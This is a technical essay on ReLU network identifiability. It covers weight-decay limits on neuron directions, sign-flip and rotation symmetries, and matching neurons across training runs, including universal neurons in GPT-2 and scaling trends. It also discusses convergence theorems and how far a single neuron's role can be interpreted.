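Although there are infinitely many neurons, their incoming weights and biases collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training points into two groups, including the case where all the points are on one side. For the four XOR points, P = 7, so the limit is 13 directions. For 10 points in general position in the plane, P = 46 and the limit is 91. Stronger weight decay makes the function flatter but doesn't change this limit.

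The surviving directions also can't be redundant. To compare them, record whether each training point is on a direction's active side, on its silent side or exactly on its kink hyperplane. The paper proves that:

- no two directions have the same record
- no record turns into another by moving points from either side onto the kink
- every direction activates at least one training point.

This excludes neurons that are inactive on all the data and pairs that shift their kinks within the same gap while staying active on the same points. It doesn't exclude a neuron and its mirror image, because their records are opposites.

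For two data points placed symmetrically around the origin, the paper gives the only places where kinks can occur. With one input and points at −r and r, they are:

| Targets | Position of the points | Possible kinks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | r < 1 | None |
| Equal | r ≥ 1 | ±1/r |
| Opposite | r < 1 | ±r (at the data points) |
| Opposite | r ≥ 1 | ±1/r |

The kinks at ±1/r come from the penalty on biases. For a given length of (w, b), a neuron responds most strongly to the point r when (w, b) is proportional to (r, 1), which puts its kink at −1/r. Kim and colleagues' two-kink network has its kinks at these positions, since 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

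The location of a kink can therefore depend on the units of the input. With data points at −10 and 10 and opposite targets, the possible kinks are at ±0.1. If we divide all inputs by 10, the points are at ±1 and so are the possible kinks, which correspond to ±10 in the original units. The thresholds for the same two measurements differ by a factor of 100, so it would be a mistake to read such a threshold as a boundary in the data.

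At any noise level above zero, training in this infinitely wide setting converges to a single distribution of neurons, whatever the initial distribution. If reflecting the inputs leaves the data unchanged, reflecting all the neurons must also leave this distribution unchanged, because otherwise there would be two equally good distributions. The network therefore contains each neuron and its mirror image in equal amounts. For a bump fitted to symmetric data, this gives the even mixture of left- and right-facing neurons. A narrow network may have too few neurons to include both, and which one it learns can depend on its initial weights.

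The theorem relies on a smoothed, capped version of ReLU that approaches the real one in a limit. Nobody has proved that the trained networks always converge to a single limit as the noise vanishes. The result about directions assumes that they converge along some sequence of settings and that weight decay stays above zero.

### How much room each solution has

Bayesian learning replaces a single trained network with a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the data. If the prior is a normal distribution centered on zero, its logarithm acts as a norm penalty. But the posterior probability around a solution also depends on how many nearby networks fit almost as well, so it can be higher around one of two solutions that have the same norm and compute the same function.

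Take inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the target

max(0, x − ⅓) + max(0, −x − ⅓) = max(0, ⅓ − x) + max(0, x + ⅓) − ⅔

The target is zero in the middle third. The two neurons on the left side of the equation are inactive there, so small errors in their weights don't affect the fit in that region. The two neurons on the right side are both active there, so their slopes have to cancel. Small errors in the weights generally disrupt this cancellation, so fewer nearby networks fit well.

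We can estimate the difference by approximating the posterior near each solution with a normal distribution. If the kinks are at ±s, the silent version has

√(1 + 16s³/(1 − s)³)

times as much probability as the canceling version, before accounting for the prior. At s = ⅓ this is √3, or about 1.7. A standard normal prior on the output bias raises the ratio to about 2.2, because the canceling version needs a bias of −⅔. The canceling version still has almost a third of the probability, and more data wouldn't reduce its share, since both versions fit perfectly and have the same number of constrained directions. If the kinks are at ±0.1, the ratio before the prior is only 1.01.

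Posterior sampling shows the same preference in a network with two inputs and three neurons whose weights point 120 degrees apart. The true biases are −⅓, the inputs fill the square from −1 to 1, and every parameter has a standard normal prior. In four runs of 20,000 samples each, the posterior put more probability on the version whose neurons are silent in the central triangle than on its mirror image. The prior also contributes to this preference because the mirror version needs an output bias of −1, whose prior density is about 0.61 times that of a zero bias.

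Lengthening one of the three true weight vectors breaks the exact cancellation, so the mirror version no longer fits perfectly. By the time the vector is about twice its original length, the samples contain practically no mirror networks.

The posterior can also remove duplicate neurons, which a norm penalty does not do. In a similar experiment with two neurons, the true weight vectors rotate toward each other until they coincide. At that point, one neuron or two copies can represent the function at the same norm, but in nearly all the samples one neuron represents it and the other has almost no effect. The posterior switches to this solution while the true vectors are still about 36 degrees apart, although a single neuron can only approximate the function at that angle. The simpler network can have more probability despite its slightly worse fit because it needs fewer precisely set parameters.

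These results concern posteriors, and ordinary training doesn't sample from one. SGD might still favor solutions with a larger region of similarly low loss around them, but that would need separate evidence.

### Why the norm can't choose a rotation

A norm penalty removes neurons that only cancel each other, as well as differences in scale. It can also determine how each kink is split between the two orientations, but for some functions several splits have the same norm. It doesn't determine the number of duplicate neurons or distinguish between rotated copies of a network.

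If a rotation g leaves the data distribution unchanged, a network with first-layer weights W and its symmetric copy with weights Wg have the same loss. They also have the same sum of squares, so

L(Wg) + λ‖Wg‖² = L(W) + λ‖W‖²

for every penalty strength λ. If W is optimal, so is Wg. The rotated copies of the four-neuron network that estimates distance from the origin therefore tie in norm as well as in error.

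Reflections and reorderings of the inputs also preserve lengths, so the penalty doesn't determine whether an XOR network looks like solution 1 or solution 3. It also doesn't favor any nonzero frequency over another in modular addition with a prime modulus.

A penalty that depends on the direction of the weights can break the tie. For instance, we could penalize the sum of the absolute values of the incoming weights instead of their squares. Four weight vectors of length 1 along the axes would have a total penalty of 4, while four along the diagonals would have a total of 4√2 ≈ 5.7. Training with this penalty would favor neurons that each depend on a single input, even though the data have no preferred direction. Architectures that freeze some weights, like those in the previous section, break the tie in a similar way.

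## Whether the same neurons appear in separately trained networks

Weight decay rules out some sets of neurons, but several sets can share the lowest penalty, so separate training runs may end with different ones. Researchers study how often this happens by training networks from different random starting weights, called seeds, and looking for neurons in one network that correspond to neurons in another.

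### How to match neurons

Unless the architecture fixes each neuron's role in advance, a neuron's position tells us nothing about its counterpart in another run. The usual remedy is to run the same inputs through both networks and calculate the correlation between the responses of every pair of neurons. Positive scaling doesn't affect a correlation. Suppose networks A and B have two neurons each, with these correlations:

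| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.1 |

There are several ways to choose partners:

- If each neuron in A takes its best partner, both choose B1.
- If every neuron must have its own partner, the pairs A1–B2 and A2–B1 give the highest total, 1.65. A1 then loses its best partner.
- If two neurons match only when each is the other's best partner, A1 and B1 match and the other two stay single.

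One-to-one assignment pairs neurons even when they have no real counterpart. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, warn that this makes the scores sensitive to noise and outliers. When layers differ in width, a soft version of the assignment can divide each neuron among several partners. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses a score based on this soft assignment, which becomes one-to-one matching when the widths are equal.

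We can also match neurons without any data. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a method that reorders the neurons in every layer to make two networks' weights overlap as much as possible. With many networks, we can pool all their neurons and group those with similar incoming weights.

### How a match can miss a flipped neuron

One network can compute the triangular bump with three right-facing neurons, whose responses never fall as x increases, and another can compute it with three left-facing neurons, whose responses never rise. All nine correlations between the two sets are therefore negative on inputs between −2 and 2. Someone who looked for high correlations would conclude that the networks had no neurons in common, although they compute the same function with the same three kinks.

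To find flipped neurons, we should compare pre-activations or incoming weights and ignore the sign. Comparing outputs isn't enough, even if we ignore the sign of their correlation. If a neuron's pre-activation w·x + b is normally distributed around zero, its output and that of its mirror image have a correlation of only −0.47, because each is zero where the other varies. Their pre-activations have a correlation of exactly −1.

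### Recovering a known network

If we know which neurons a network should contain, we can check whether a matching method finds them. Martinelli and colleagues did this with a method called Expand-and-Cluster, which tries to reconstruct a teacher network from its outputs:

1. Train several students, each wider than the teacher, to imitate it.
2. Pool the students' incoming weight vectors. For ReLU, compare only their directions, after choosing signs by convention.
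3. Group similar vectors, and keep the large groups whose members point in nearly the same direction.
4. Build a network with one neuron from each group, correct its output with an affine map if necessary, and train it briefly.

The method works because a student that reproduces the teacher exactly must represent each of the teacher's neurons at least once, while surplus neurons can point in any direction and so tend to differ between students. The extra width also makes training easier. For one teacher with four neurons, none of 20 four-neuron students reached zero loss, but the researchers reconstructed the teacher exactly from wider students.

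They then tried the method on 150 artificial teachers, made difficult by many parallel hyperplanes. With students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118 (79%). The number of neurons was exactly right in 111 of these cases and up to four too many in the other seven. The teachers used the activation function softplus(z) + sigmoid(4z), which has no sign or scaling symmetry, so the method could also recover each neuron's orientation.

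Martinelli and colleagues also reconstructed one-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The angle in the table corresponds to the average cosine distance between the true and recovered incoming weights.

| Data | Activation | Teacher's neurons | Recovered neurons per teacher neuron | Angle | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softplus + sigmoid | 256 | 1.01 | 1.2° | Nothing |
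| MNIST | Tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.9° | Sign |
| MNIST | GELU | 64 | 1.08 | 1.0° | Sign |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 1.7° | Sign and scale |
| CIFAR-10 | Softplus + sigmoid | 64 | 1.00 | 5.7° | Nothing |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 4.0° | Sign and scale |

A student's other neurons can compensate for a sign flip, so the ReLU results are good evidence that the directions of the kink hyperplanes recur across students, but not that neurons are active on the same side of them. The result for the ReLU network trained on photographs is also weaker than the small angle suggests, because the method returned almost twice as many neurons as the teacher had. Either some teacher neurons were split between groups, or some recurring vectors weren't in the teacher at all.

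The same neurons are also more likely to recur in these experiments than in ordinary training, because every student trains on the exact outputs of one network until it reproduces them almost perfectly. Networks that learn from labels have no such common function to copy, and they can reach the same accuracy while computing different functions.

### Image networks

An early comparison of ordinary training runs found that the networks shared some neurons but not others. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

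Li and colleagues matched each first-layer neuron with the most correlated neuron in another network, and the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. One-to-one assignment gave most neurons the same match, especially those with high correlations. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much less correlated. They suggest that this happens when networks use different numbers of neurons for the same purpose. If one network has six neurons that respond to faces and another has five, one of the six has no good match.

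They conclude that groups of neurons in different networks span the same low-dimensional subspaces, but that the individual neurons within a subspace can differ between networks. We would expect this if the data determined which combinations of features were useful but not how to divide them among neurons.

Later comparisons support the idea that individual neurons are somewhat meaningful. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared dozens of vision models in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. Matching single neurons gave lower scores than methods that allow rotations or other linear maps, but still well above chance. If each network represented a shared subspace in a random rotation, matching neurons one to one would work no better than chance.

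### Language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied a stricter test to five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's responses to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other versions. To account for high correlations that occur by chance, they repeated the comparison after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. They counted a neuron as universal if its highest correlation with a real neuron exceeded its highest correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5, on average over the other four versions.

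By this standard, very few neurons recur. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test on the small version of the model at several points in training and with several thresholds. They compared one pair of networks at a time instead of averaging over four, which may partly explain why the shares of recurring neurons they found are a little higher.

| Networks | Measured by | Threshold | Universal neurons |
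|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | Gurnee and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M | Gurnee and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| GPT2-small | Gurnee and colleagues | 0.5 | 4.2% |
| GPT2-small, 300,000 steps | Nandan and colleagues | 0.4 | 11.3% |
| GPT2-small, 300,000 steps | Nandan and colleagues | 0.5 | 5.7% |
| GPT2-small, 300,000 steps | Nandan and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.4% |

The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no principled way to choose one. It may also depend on the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that GPT2-medium could have fewer universal neurons than GPT2-small simply because the highest correlation expected by chance grows faster with model size than the highest real correlation.

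A neuron that faces the opposite way in another run can't pass this test, because the test requires a positive correlation. GPT-2's fixed skip connections prevent exact flips of single neurons, but two runs needn't compute the same function, so one could still learn a neuron that faces the other way and use it differently. The test therefore doesn't measure how many more neurons share only a boundary with a neuron in another run.

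For the neurons that pass, both the boundary and the active side recur across networks. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have negative pre-activations and occasionally very positive ones, so they respond to a small, distinctive part of the data. Many respond to something easy to interpret, such as a comma in the previous token or medical text. A neuron that is universal with respect to one run tends to be universal with respect to the others.

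Universal neurons appear early in training. Nandan and colleagues found that 4.7% of neurons passed the 0.5 threshold after 100,000 steps, and that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero also changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that universal neurons tend to have larger weights, which could partly explain the larger effect, so the result doesn't show that neurons recur because they are important.

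### Larger models

The newest measurements compare models that differ in more than their random seeds. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons between four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They kept pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match, without requiring the correlation to exceed a fixed threshold, so the counts aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2.

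The number of matched neurons grew with the total number of neurons N roughly as N^0.5 to N^0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the proportion that match is about 60% lower. Vision models showed a similar trend. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend, so the growth isn't just a result of having more neurons to choose from.

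Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which features compete for neurons. The rth most important feature has importance r^(−β), and sᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network maximizes

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ)

while the sum of all sᵣ can't exceed a budget proportional to N. The solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff r₀, and zero beyond it. Spending the whole budget makes r₀^β proportional to N, so the number of well-isolated features grows as N^(1/β). The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. If well-isolated features produce recurring neurons and mixtures of features differ from run to run, recurring neurons will be a shrinking minority.

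The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

This method also uses signed correlations. Some of the models, such as Qwen2.5, have SwiGLU neurons, whose sign is arbitrary like that of tanh neurons, so signed correlations could miss many good matches.

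Sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to break a network's activations into simpler features, don't always learn the same features either. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match under a different seed when the autoencoder had 512 features, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768. As with neurons, larger autoencoders had more matches in total, but a smaller share of their features matched.

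### The case for convergence

The idea that harder tasks leave room for fewer solutions is called contravariance. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn it into theorems about when similar networks must have the same neurons. They define two kinds of agreement between networks A and B:

- **Weak alignment.** An affine map that keeps distinct points distinct turns A's pre-activations in a layer into B's, for every input in the data.
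- **Strong alignment.** The map also pairs the neurons, so that each neuron's pre-activation in B is a constant α times its partner's in A.

Weak alignment by itself allows a neuron in B to be any mixture of neurons in A. By the first theorem, if two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used neuron in the earlier layer has a strong match. A neuron is used if the data cross its kink hyperplane and its outgoing weights aren't all zero. The proof also requires each used neuron to have a part of its hyperplane that no other used neuron shares.

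The argument resembles the uniqueness proofs for functions. The map from one layer's pre-activations to the next layer's bends exactly where a used neuron switches on or off. An affine map adds no bends, and it removes none if it keeps distinct points distinct, so both networks must bend at the same places. Each used neuron in A therefore matches a neuron in B with the same boundary. Their pre-activations are multiples of each other because they are affine functions that are zero on the same hyperplane.

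The multiple α can be negative. Multiplying the pre-activations of one version of the triangular bump by −1 gives those of the other, and the two versions have equal outputs. Under the theorem, the networks are perfectly aligned, with each neuron matched to its mirror image, even though all nine correlations between their responses are negative. Strong alignment thus shows that two neurons share a boundary, but not that they respond to the same inputs.

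To connect alignment with task difficulty, Yamins and Nayebi let m be the fewest used neurons with which a network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss. In a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d must then have strong matches. For example, if a task requires 60 used neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the layer's neurons must have strong matches.

The theorem assumes a lot by requiring agreement in two layers. A linear map relates the pre-activations of the four-neuron network that estimates distance from the origin to those of its copy rotated by 45 degrees. But no affine map turns one network's output into the other's, so the theorem doesn't apply. In modular addition, networks that have learned different frequencies don't meet the condition even in the hidden layer.

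A second set of theorems assumes only that the networks agree in the last layer. If the networks are minimal at every earlier step, strong alignment spreads backward through the layers, except for a measure-zero set of parameters. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. As support, they cite image networks trained from different seeds. Linear maps between these networks worked well before each nonlinearity and much worse after it, as one would expect if the nonlinearities weren't redundant.

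"Minimal" here requires that the functions of a layer's distinct units can be told apart in a precise technical sense, which is a stronger condition than having no superfluous neurons. Grillo and Montúfar's examples showed that having no superfluous neurons isn't enough for uniqueness, so these theorems depend heavily on the stronger condition.

Real networks agree only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions that allow for errors. But the guarantee can weaken quickly with depth. If the error can double at each layer, the squared error can grow by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 over five layers. Yamins and Nayebi haven't yet calculated the constants for actual networks, so we don't know whether the bounds guarantee anything in practice.

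### The case against convergence

Theiss and colleagues study how much the representations of two networks can differ when both compute exactly the same function. They calculate each network's representational similarity matrix on a fixed set of inputs, then correlate the entries above its diagonal with those of a reference matrix, which might come from another network or from brain recordings.

A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the function, but it still contributes to the matrix. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 100, its contribution grows by a factor of 10,000 and can overwhelm all the others. With enough surplus neurons, we can shape the whole matrix this way.

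Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible scores grows with width until it reaches a maximum that is the same for every function. If the reference matrix comes from another ReLU network tested on the same inputs, the score can be arbitrarily close to 1, even if the two networks compute completely different functions.

The range can extend almost all the way from −1 to 1 for any reference matrix if no test input is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. Inputs with many dimensions, such as images, usually meet this condition if there are at most d + 1 of them, where d is the number of dimensions. For P test inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 surplus neurons are always enough, which is 44 for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100.

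They argue from this that harder tasks needn't make networks more alike. Harder tasks may require more neurons, but people also train larger models for them. If the number of surplus neurons grows along with the number required, the range of possible solutions doesn't have to narrow.

### Which assumptions separate them

The two sets of theorems are compatible because one concerns matches between individual used neurons and the other concerns similarity matrices computed over all neurons. Suppose two one-layer networks have 100 neurons each. They have the same 60 used neurons, and the other 40 in each network have outgoing weights of zero. Every used neuron has a strong match, as Yamins and Nayebi's theorem requires, but the similarity matrices can still be almost unrelated because the 40 unused neurons can dominate them.

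The scale and duplication of neurons cause a similar discrepancy even when every neuron is used. Strong alignment ignores both, while a similarity matrix gives more weight to neurons with large responses or several copies. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge this, citing Theiss and colleagues, and propose removing the parts of the matrix that don't affect the function before comparing networks. Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the minimum-norm solution can make the matrix unique.

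They disagree about how much surplus real networks have. Yamins and Nayebi think that m/d may be moderate or high, because larger language models keep getting better, which suggests that the added neurons are useful. This evidence is only indirect, because a model can improve when just a tenth of its new neurons do something useful, and because m counts the neurons that every good solution needs, which may be far fewer than a particular network uses. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m/d by removing neurons or retraining narrower networks.

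The low shares of universal neurons in language models make it risky to assume that the convergence theorems' conditions hold in practice. These low shares don't refute the theorems, because models trained from different seeds compute somewhat different functions, and the tests count neurons that face opposite ways as unmatched. The share of matched neurons also falls in larger models, which fits a growing surplus of neurons or more mixing of features better than the idea that better performance forces most neurons to agree.

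A more direct test would remove as many neurons as possible from two trained networks without increasing their loss, then match the remaining neurons by their pre-activations, ignoring sign. If most neurons still had no counterpart, surplus width and sign flips couldn't be the main reason for the mismatch.

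## What can be read from a single neuron

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights (3, 4), bias −10 and outgoing weight 1 has the kink line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, where the slope of its output changes by 5. When both inputs are between −5 and 5, its output is largest at (5, 5), where it equals 25.

Another network that does the task equally well may contain a different version of this neuron:

- After a sign flip, the weights are (−3, −4) and the bias is 10. The kink line and the slope change stay the same, but the strongest response in the square is now 45, at (−5, −5).
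- If reversing the sign of x₁ leaves the data unchanged, a symmetric copy has weights (−3, 4). The slope still changes by 5, but along a different line, and the strongest response is at (−5, 5).
- If all the data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, a neuron with weights (7, 0) and the same bias gives the same response to every data point. Its kink line is x₁ = 10/7, and the slope changes by 7 there.

The table applies the same three changes to the claims that people commonly make about a neuron in a one-layer network.

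| Claim | After a sign flip | In a symmetric copy | With limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kink location | Same | Can move | Can move between or beyond data points, or tilt if the data lie in a subspace |
| Size of the slope jump | Same | Same under rotations and reflections | Can change |
| Active side | Reversed | Can change | Can change, for example if the kink lies outside the data |
| Response size at a given input | Changes | Can change | Can change |
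| Top-activating inputs | Move to the other side of the kink | Become their symmetric images | Can change, even among the data points |
| Place in a set | Same if whole neurons flip; partial flips add neurons | Relations between neurons stay the same, but roles can move | Neurons can merge, split or trade weights |

No claim about a single neuron holds under all three changes. A sign flip preserves a neuron's kink location and jump size, so these are the safest things to report if we know the function on all inputs and it bends at that hyperplane. Even then, several neurons may contribute to the jump. In deeper networks, some kinks do not appear in the output, and kink locations can also change.

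This is partly a weakness of ReLU. Theiss and colleagues prove that every neuron of a minimal tanh network reappears, up to a nonzero scale factor, in every network obtained from it by the symmetries they list, whereas for ReLU only the essential hyperplanes are guaranteed to reappear.

### The objection that we have the weights

An interpreter usually has the network's weights, so they can tell which side of its boundary a neuron is active on by reading the weights or running an input. Some other network computes the same function with the neuron reversed, but that seems to matter little for understanding this one. Similarly, someone debugging a program needs to know what the existing code does, even though it could have been written differently.

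I think this objection is correct for claims about a particular network. Which inputs activate a neuron, what it adds to the output and what happens when we delete it are all facts about that network, and they remain true even if a mirror version exists. If a neuron reliably fires on harmful text, we can use it as a detector without knowing whether a retrained model would have the same neuron.

This also applies to one network at different times. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a finetuned language model with the same neuron in the base model to find hidden behaviors that finetuning introduced. Because finetuning starts from the base model's weights, a neuron's position identifies it well across the two models, which it wouldn't do across separate training runs. They find that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

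Two other kinds of claim need evidence beyond the network's weights. "The task requires a neuron that detects this" is a claim about every good solution, and "a retrained network will have this neuron" is a claim about what training tends to produce. Deleting a neuron and seeing the loss rise supports neither claim, because another network might solve the task with different neurons, as the XOR solutions did.

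Theorems can sometimes support a claim about what the task requires, but usually not a claim about a neuron's sign. The ReLU result of Yamins and Nayebi identifies neurons only up to sign and positive scale, and it needs a separate assumption, that the linear terms left by sign changes don't cancel, to rule out flips. A claim that a neuron would reappear after retraining needs evidence from several runs, especially since recurrence rates in language models are low.

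Having the weights doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of this network either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. They recommend treating an explanation as an inference from measurements and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a ReLU layer with a flippable set, the mirror network is one such alternative. If an explanation of the network's output fails for the mirror network, it describes the network's implementation rather than the function it computes.

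The choice of inputs to measure matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the recent work on neurons, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behavior in new situations. A list of top-activating inputs from ordinary text may miss what a neuron does in those situations. With the weights, we can at least compute its response to any input we think of, including inputs that training never constrained.

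### High output or zero output

People usually read a high output as evidence that a feature is present. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025) proposes instead that a small output means the input is close to something the network has learned. For a ReLU neuron, *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) takes the learned region to be the whole half-space where the output is zero, so a positive output measures how far the input is from that region.

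A flip exchanges the inputs that the two readings pick out:

| Reading | max(0, x − 1) | Mirror image, max(0, 1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| High output is evidence for a feature | x > 1 | x < 1 |
| Zero output is membership of a region | x ≤ 1 | x ≥ 1 |

Except at the boundary, the inputs that count as evidence for one neuron are those in its mirror image's region, where the mirror image outputs zero. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because a neuron's output also ranks the inputs by strength of evidence. For max(0, x − 1), x = 4 is stronger evidence than x = 2, but both are equally members of the region where the mirror image, max(0, 1 − x), outputs zero.

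If a neuron can flip, we can't determine from the function which reading is right. Oursland agrees that a network performs the same operations under either reading, and describes the change as semantic. Any support for the second reading has to come from how networks train.

In the 2025 paper, Oursland trained networks with 128 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), 20 times per design. Some designs applied a second ReLU or absolute value to the ten digit scores. The training loss is lowest when the correct digit has the highest final score, so the second activation must give the correct digit a high output. Other designs also negated the scores after the second activation, so the correct digit's output must be near zero before the negation.

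| Treatment of the digit scores | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| No second activation | 96.62% | 95.87% |
| Correct digit must have a high output | 56.31% | 95.95% |
| Correct digit must have an output near zero | 96.46% | 92.25% |

The ReLU networks did much better when a low output marked the correct digit, but the absolute-value networks did slightly worse. Oursland acknowledges that this complicates the hypothesis.

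Dead outputs could explain the ReLU result without any general preference for distances. Without negation, images of a digit raise that digit's score during training, and images of the other nine digits lower it. The score can easily become zero on every image, and then it receives no gradient. Negation reverses these effects. An absolute value doesn't go dead in this way, but it is near zero only close to a hyperplane, and fitting all of a digit's images there is harder than fitting them in a half-space. The experiment restricts the output scores and leaves the hidden neurons unchanged, so it gives little evidence about how to read a hidden neuron.

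Oursland's unfinished report on XOR, *Prototype Surfaces in Neural Networks* (2025), describes a single unit that outputs |w·x + b|. The unit solved XOR in all 250 runs, and each time its hyperplane passed through the points labeled false and lay √2 from the points labeled true. If the target for "false" is zero, no other arrangement fits, because |w·x + b| is zero only on the hyperplane. The hyperplane's position therefore doesn't by itself show that the unit learned a region for "false".

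In the two-neuron XOR networks described earlier, which had free outgoing weights and an output bias, either class could be the silent one. The points that activated neither neuron were labeled 0 in one of the two most common solutions and 1 in the other. Both readings also fit equally well, because the silent points make up one class and the active points the other.

The second reading is correct in networks whose training objective enforces it. Oursland (2026) trains a single ReLU layer to minimize −log Σ exp(−dⱼ), where dⱼ is the output of neuron j, along with penalties that stop the outputs from becoming constant or redundant. If two neurons output 0 and 2, the one at 0 gets 88% of the responsibility for the input and the other gets 12%. No later layer can correct for a sign flip, so a flip generally changes the loss, and an output of zero does mean a match. A simple classifier reached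 93.4% accuracy using these activations, against 90.3% using those of a standard sparse autoencoder, although there were few trials. Ordinary networks don't have such an objective for their hidden neurons.

An ordinary neuron is often more usefully described by whichever side of the kink contains fewer inputs, whether or not the neuron is active there. If that side contains 1% of the data, learning that an input is on it gives 6.6 bits of information, compared with 0.01 bits for the other side. This rule gives the same description before and after a flip. It usually agrees with the first reading for the universal neurons in GPT-2, which are mostly inactive and occasionally fire strongly.

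### Why neurons and not arbitrary directions

Even if a neuron's orientation is arbitrary, the choice of neurons as units need not be. We could describe a layer's activity along any set of axes, each a weighted mixture of neurons, but *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to prefer the neurons' own axes.

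An invertible linear change before the activation function is sometimes equivalent to a linear change after it. This holds for an invertible matrix A if some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. If σ is the identity, every invertible A qualifies, so no axes are special. If σ is ReLU, A can only reorder the coordinates and scale each by a positive factor.

A rotation by 45 degrees shows why other matrices fail. The vectors (1, −1) and (1, −2) both become (1, 0) after ReLU. If we rotate the original vectors first, they become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), and ReLU then gives (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No matrix B can turn the single vector (1, 0) into both of these.

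Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse, which shows that the symmetries of ReLU single out the neuron axes. If every reordering and positive scaling of the neurons maps a finite set of rays from the origin to itself, then each ray in the set lies along a neuron's axis, in the positive or negative direction.

They tested this on a small image network by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. A random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did, as the theory predicts.

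They then counted how many units in image networks matched a human-labeled concept, and repeated the count after rotating the axes. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number fell as the rotation increased. It didn't fall in a version without the ReLU at the measured layer, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. This is good evidence that the activation function matters, not just the habit of looking at neurons. The networks without the activation function also had far fewer interpretable units, whichever axes were used.

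Sign flips aren't among these symmetries, because flipping a neuron requires a correction from outside it. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer neurons to mixtures of neurons, but not to prefer a neuron to its mirror image in a network that can supply the correction.

Having privileged neuron axes doesn't imply that two networks have the same neurons. The four-neuron network that estimates distance from the origin and its copy rotated by 45 degrees both have such axes, but their neurons respond to different combinations of the inputs. When Godfrey and colleagues joined the first layers of one trained image network to the last layers of another, reordering and rescaling the neurons at the join kept the accuracy loss below 10 percentage points at all but one layer. A general affine map almost eliminated the loss. This suggests that much, but not all, of the difference between the networks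 was in the order and scale of their neurons.

In language models, the preference for native axes is weaker. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, distinguish whether an axis recurs in other systems from whether it corresponds to something interpretable. They studied the coordinates of each layer's hidden state in 12 models. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most correlated axis in another, ignoring sign, then measured that pair's correlation on new sentences.

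The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The difference is small, but all 12 pairs of models showed it. Native axes also matched human brain responses and linguistic features better than randomly rotated ones. A rotation chosen to fit the target matched them even better, which is why de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical." Their results are evidence that the axes are not completely arbitrary, but most of the agreement they measured would remain after a random rotation.

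### The recent case for reading neurons directly

The neurons of current language models seem much easier to interpret than researchers believed a few years ago. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% aren't yet understood. Cammarata presents these figures as rough, because they depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

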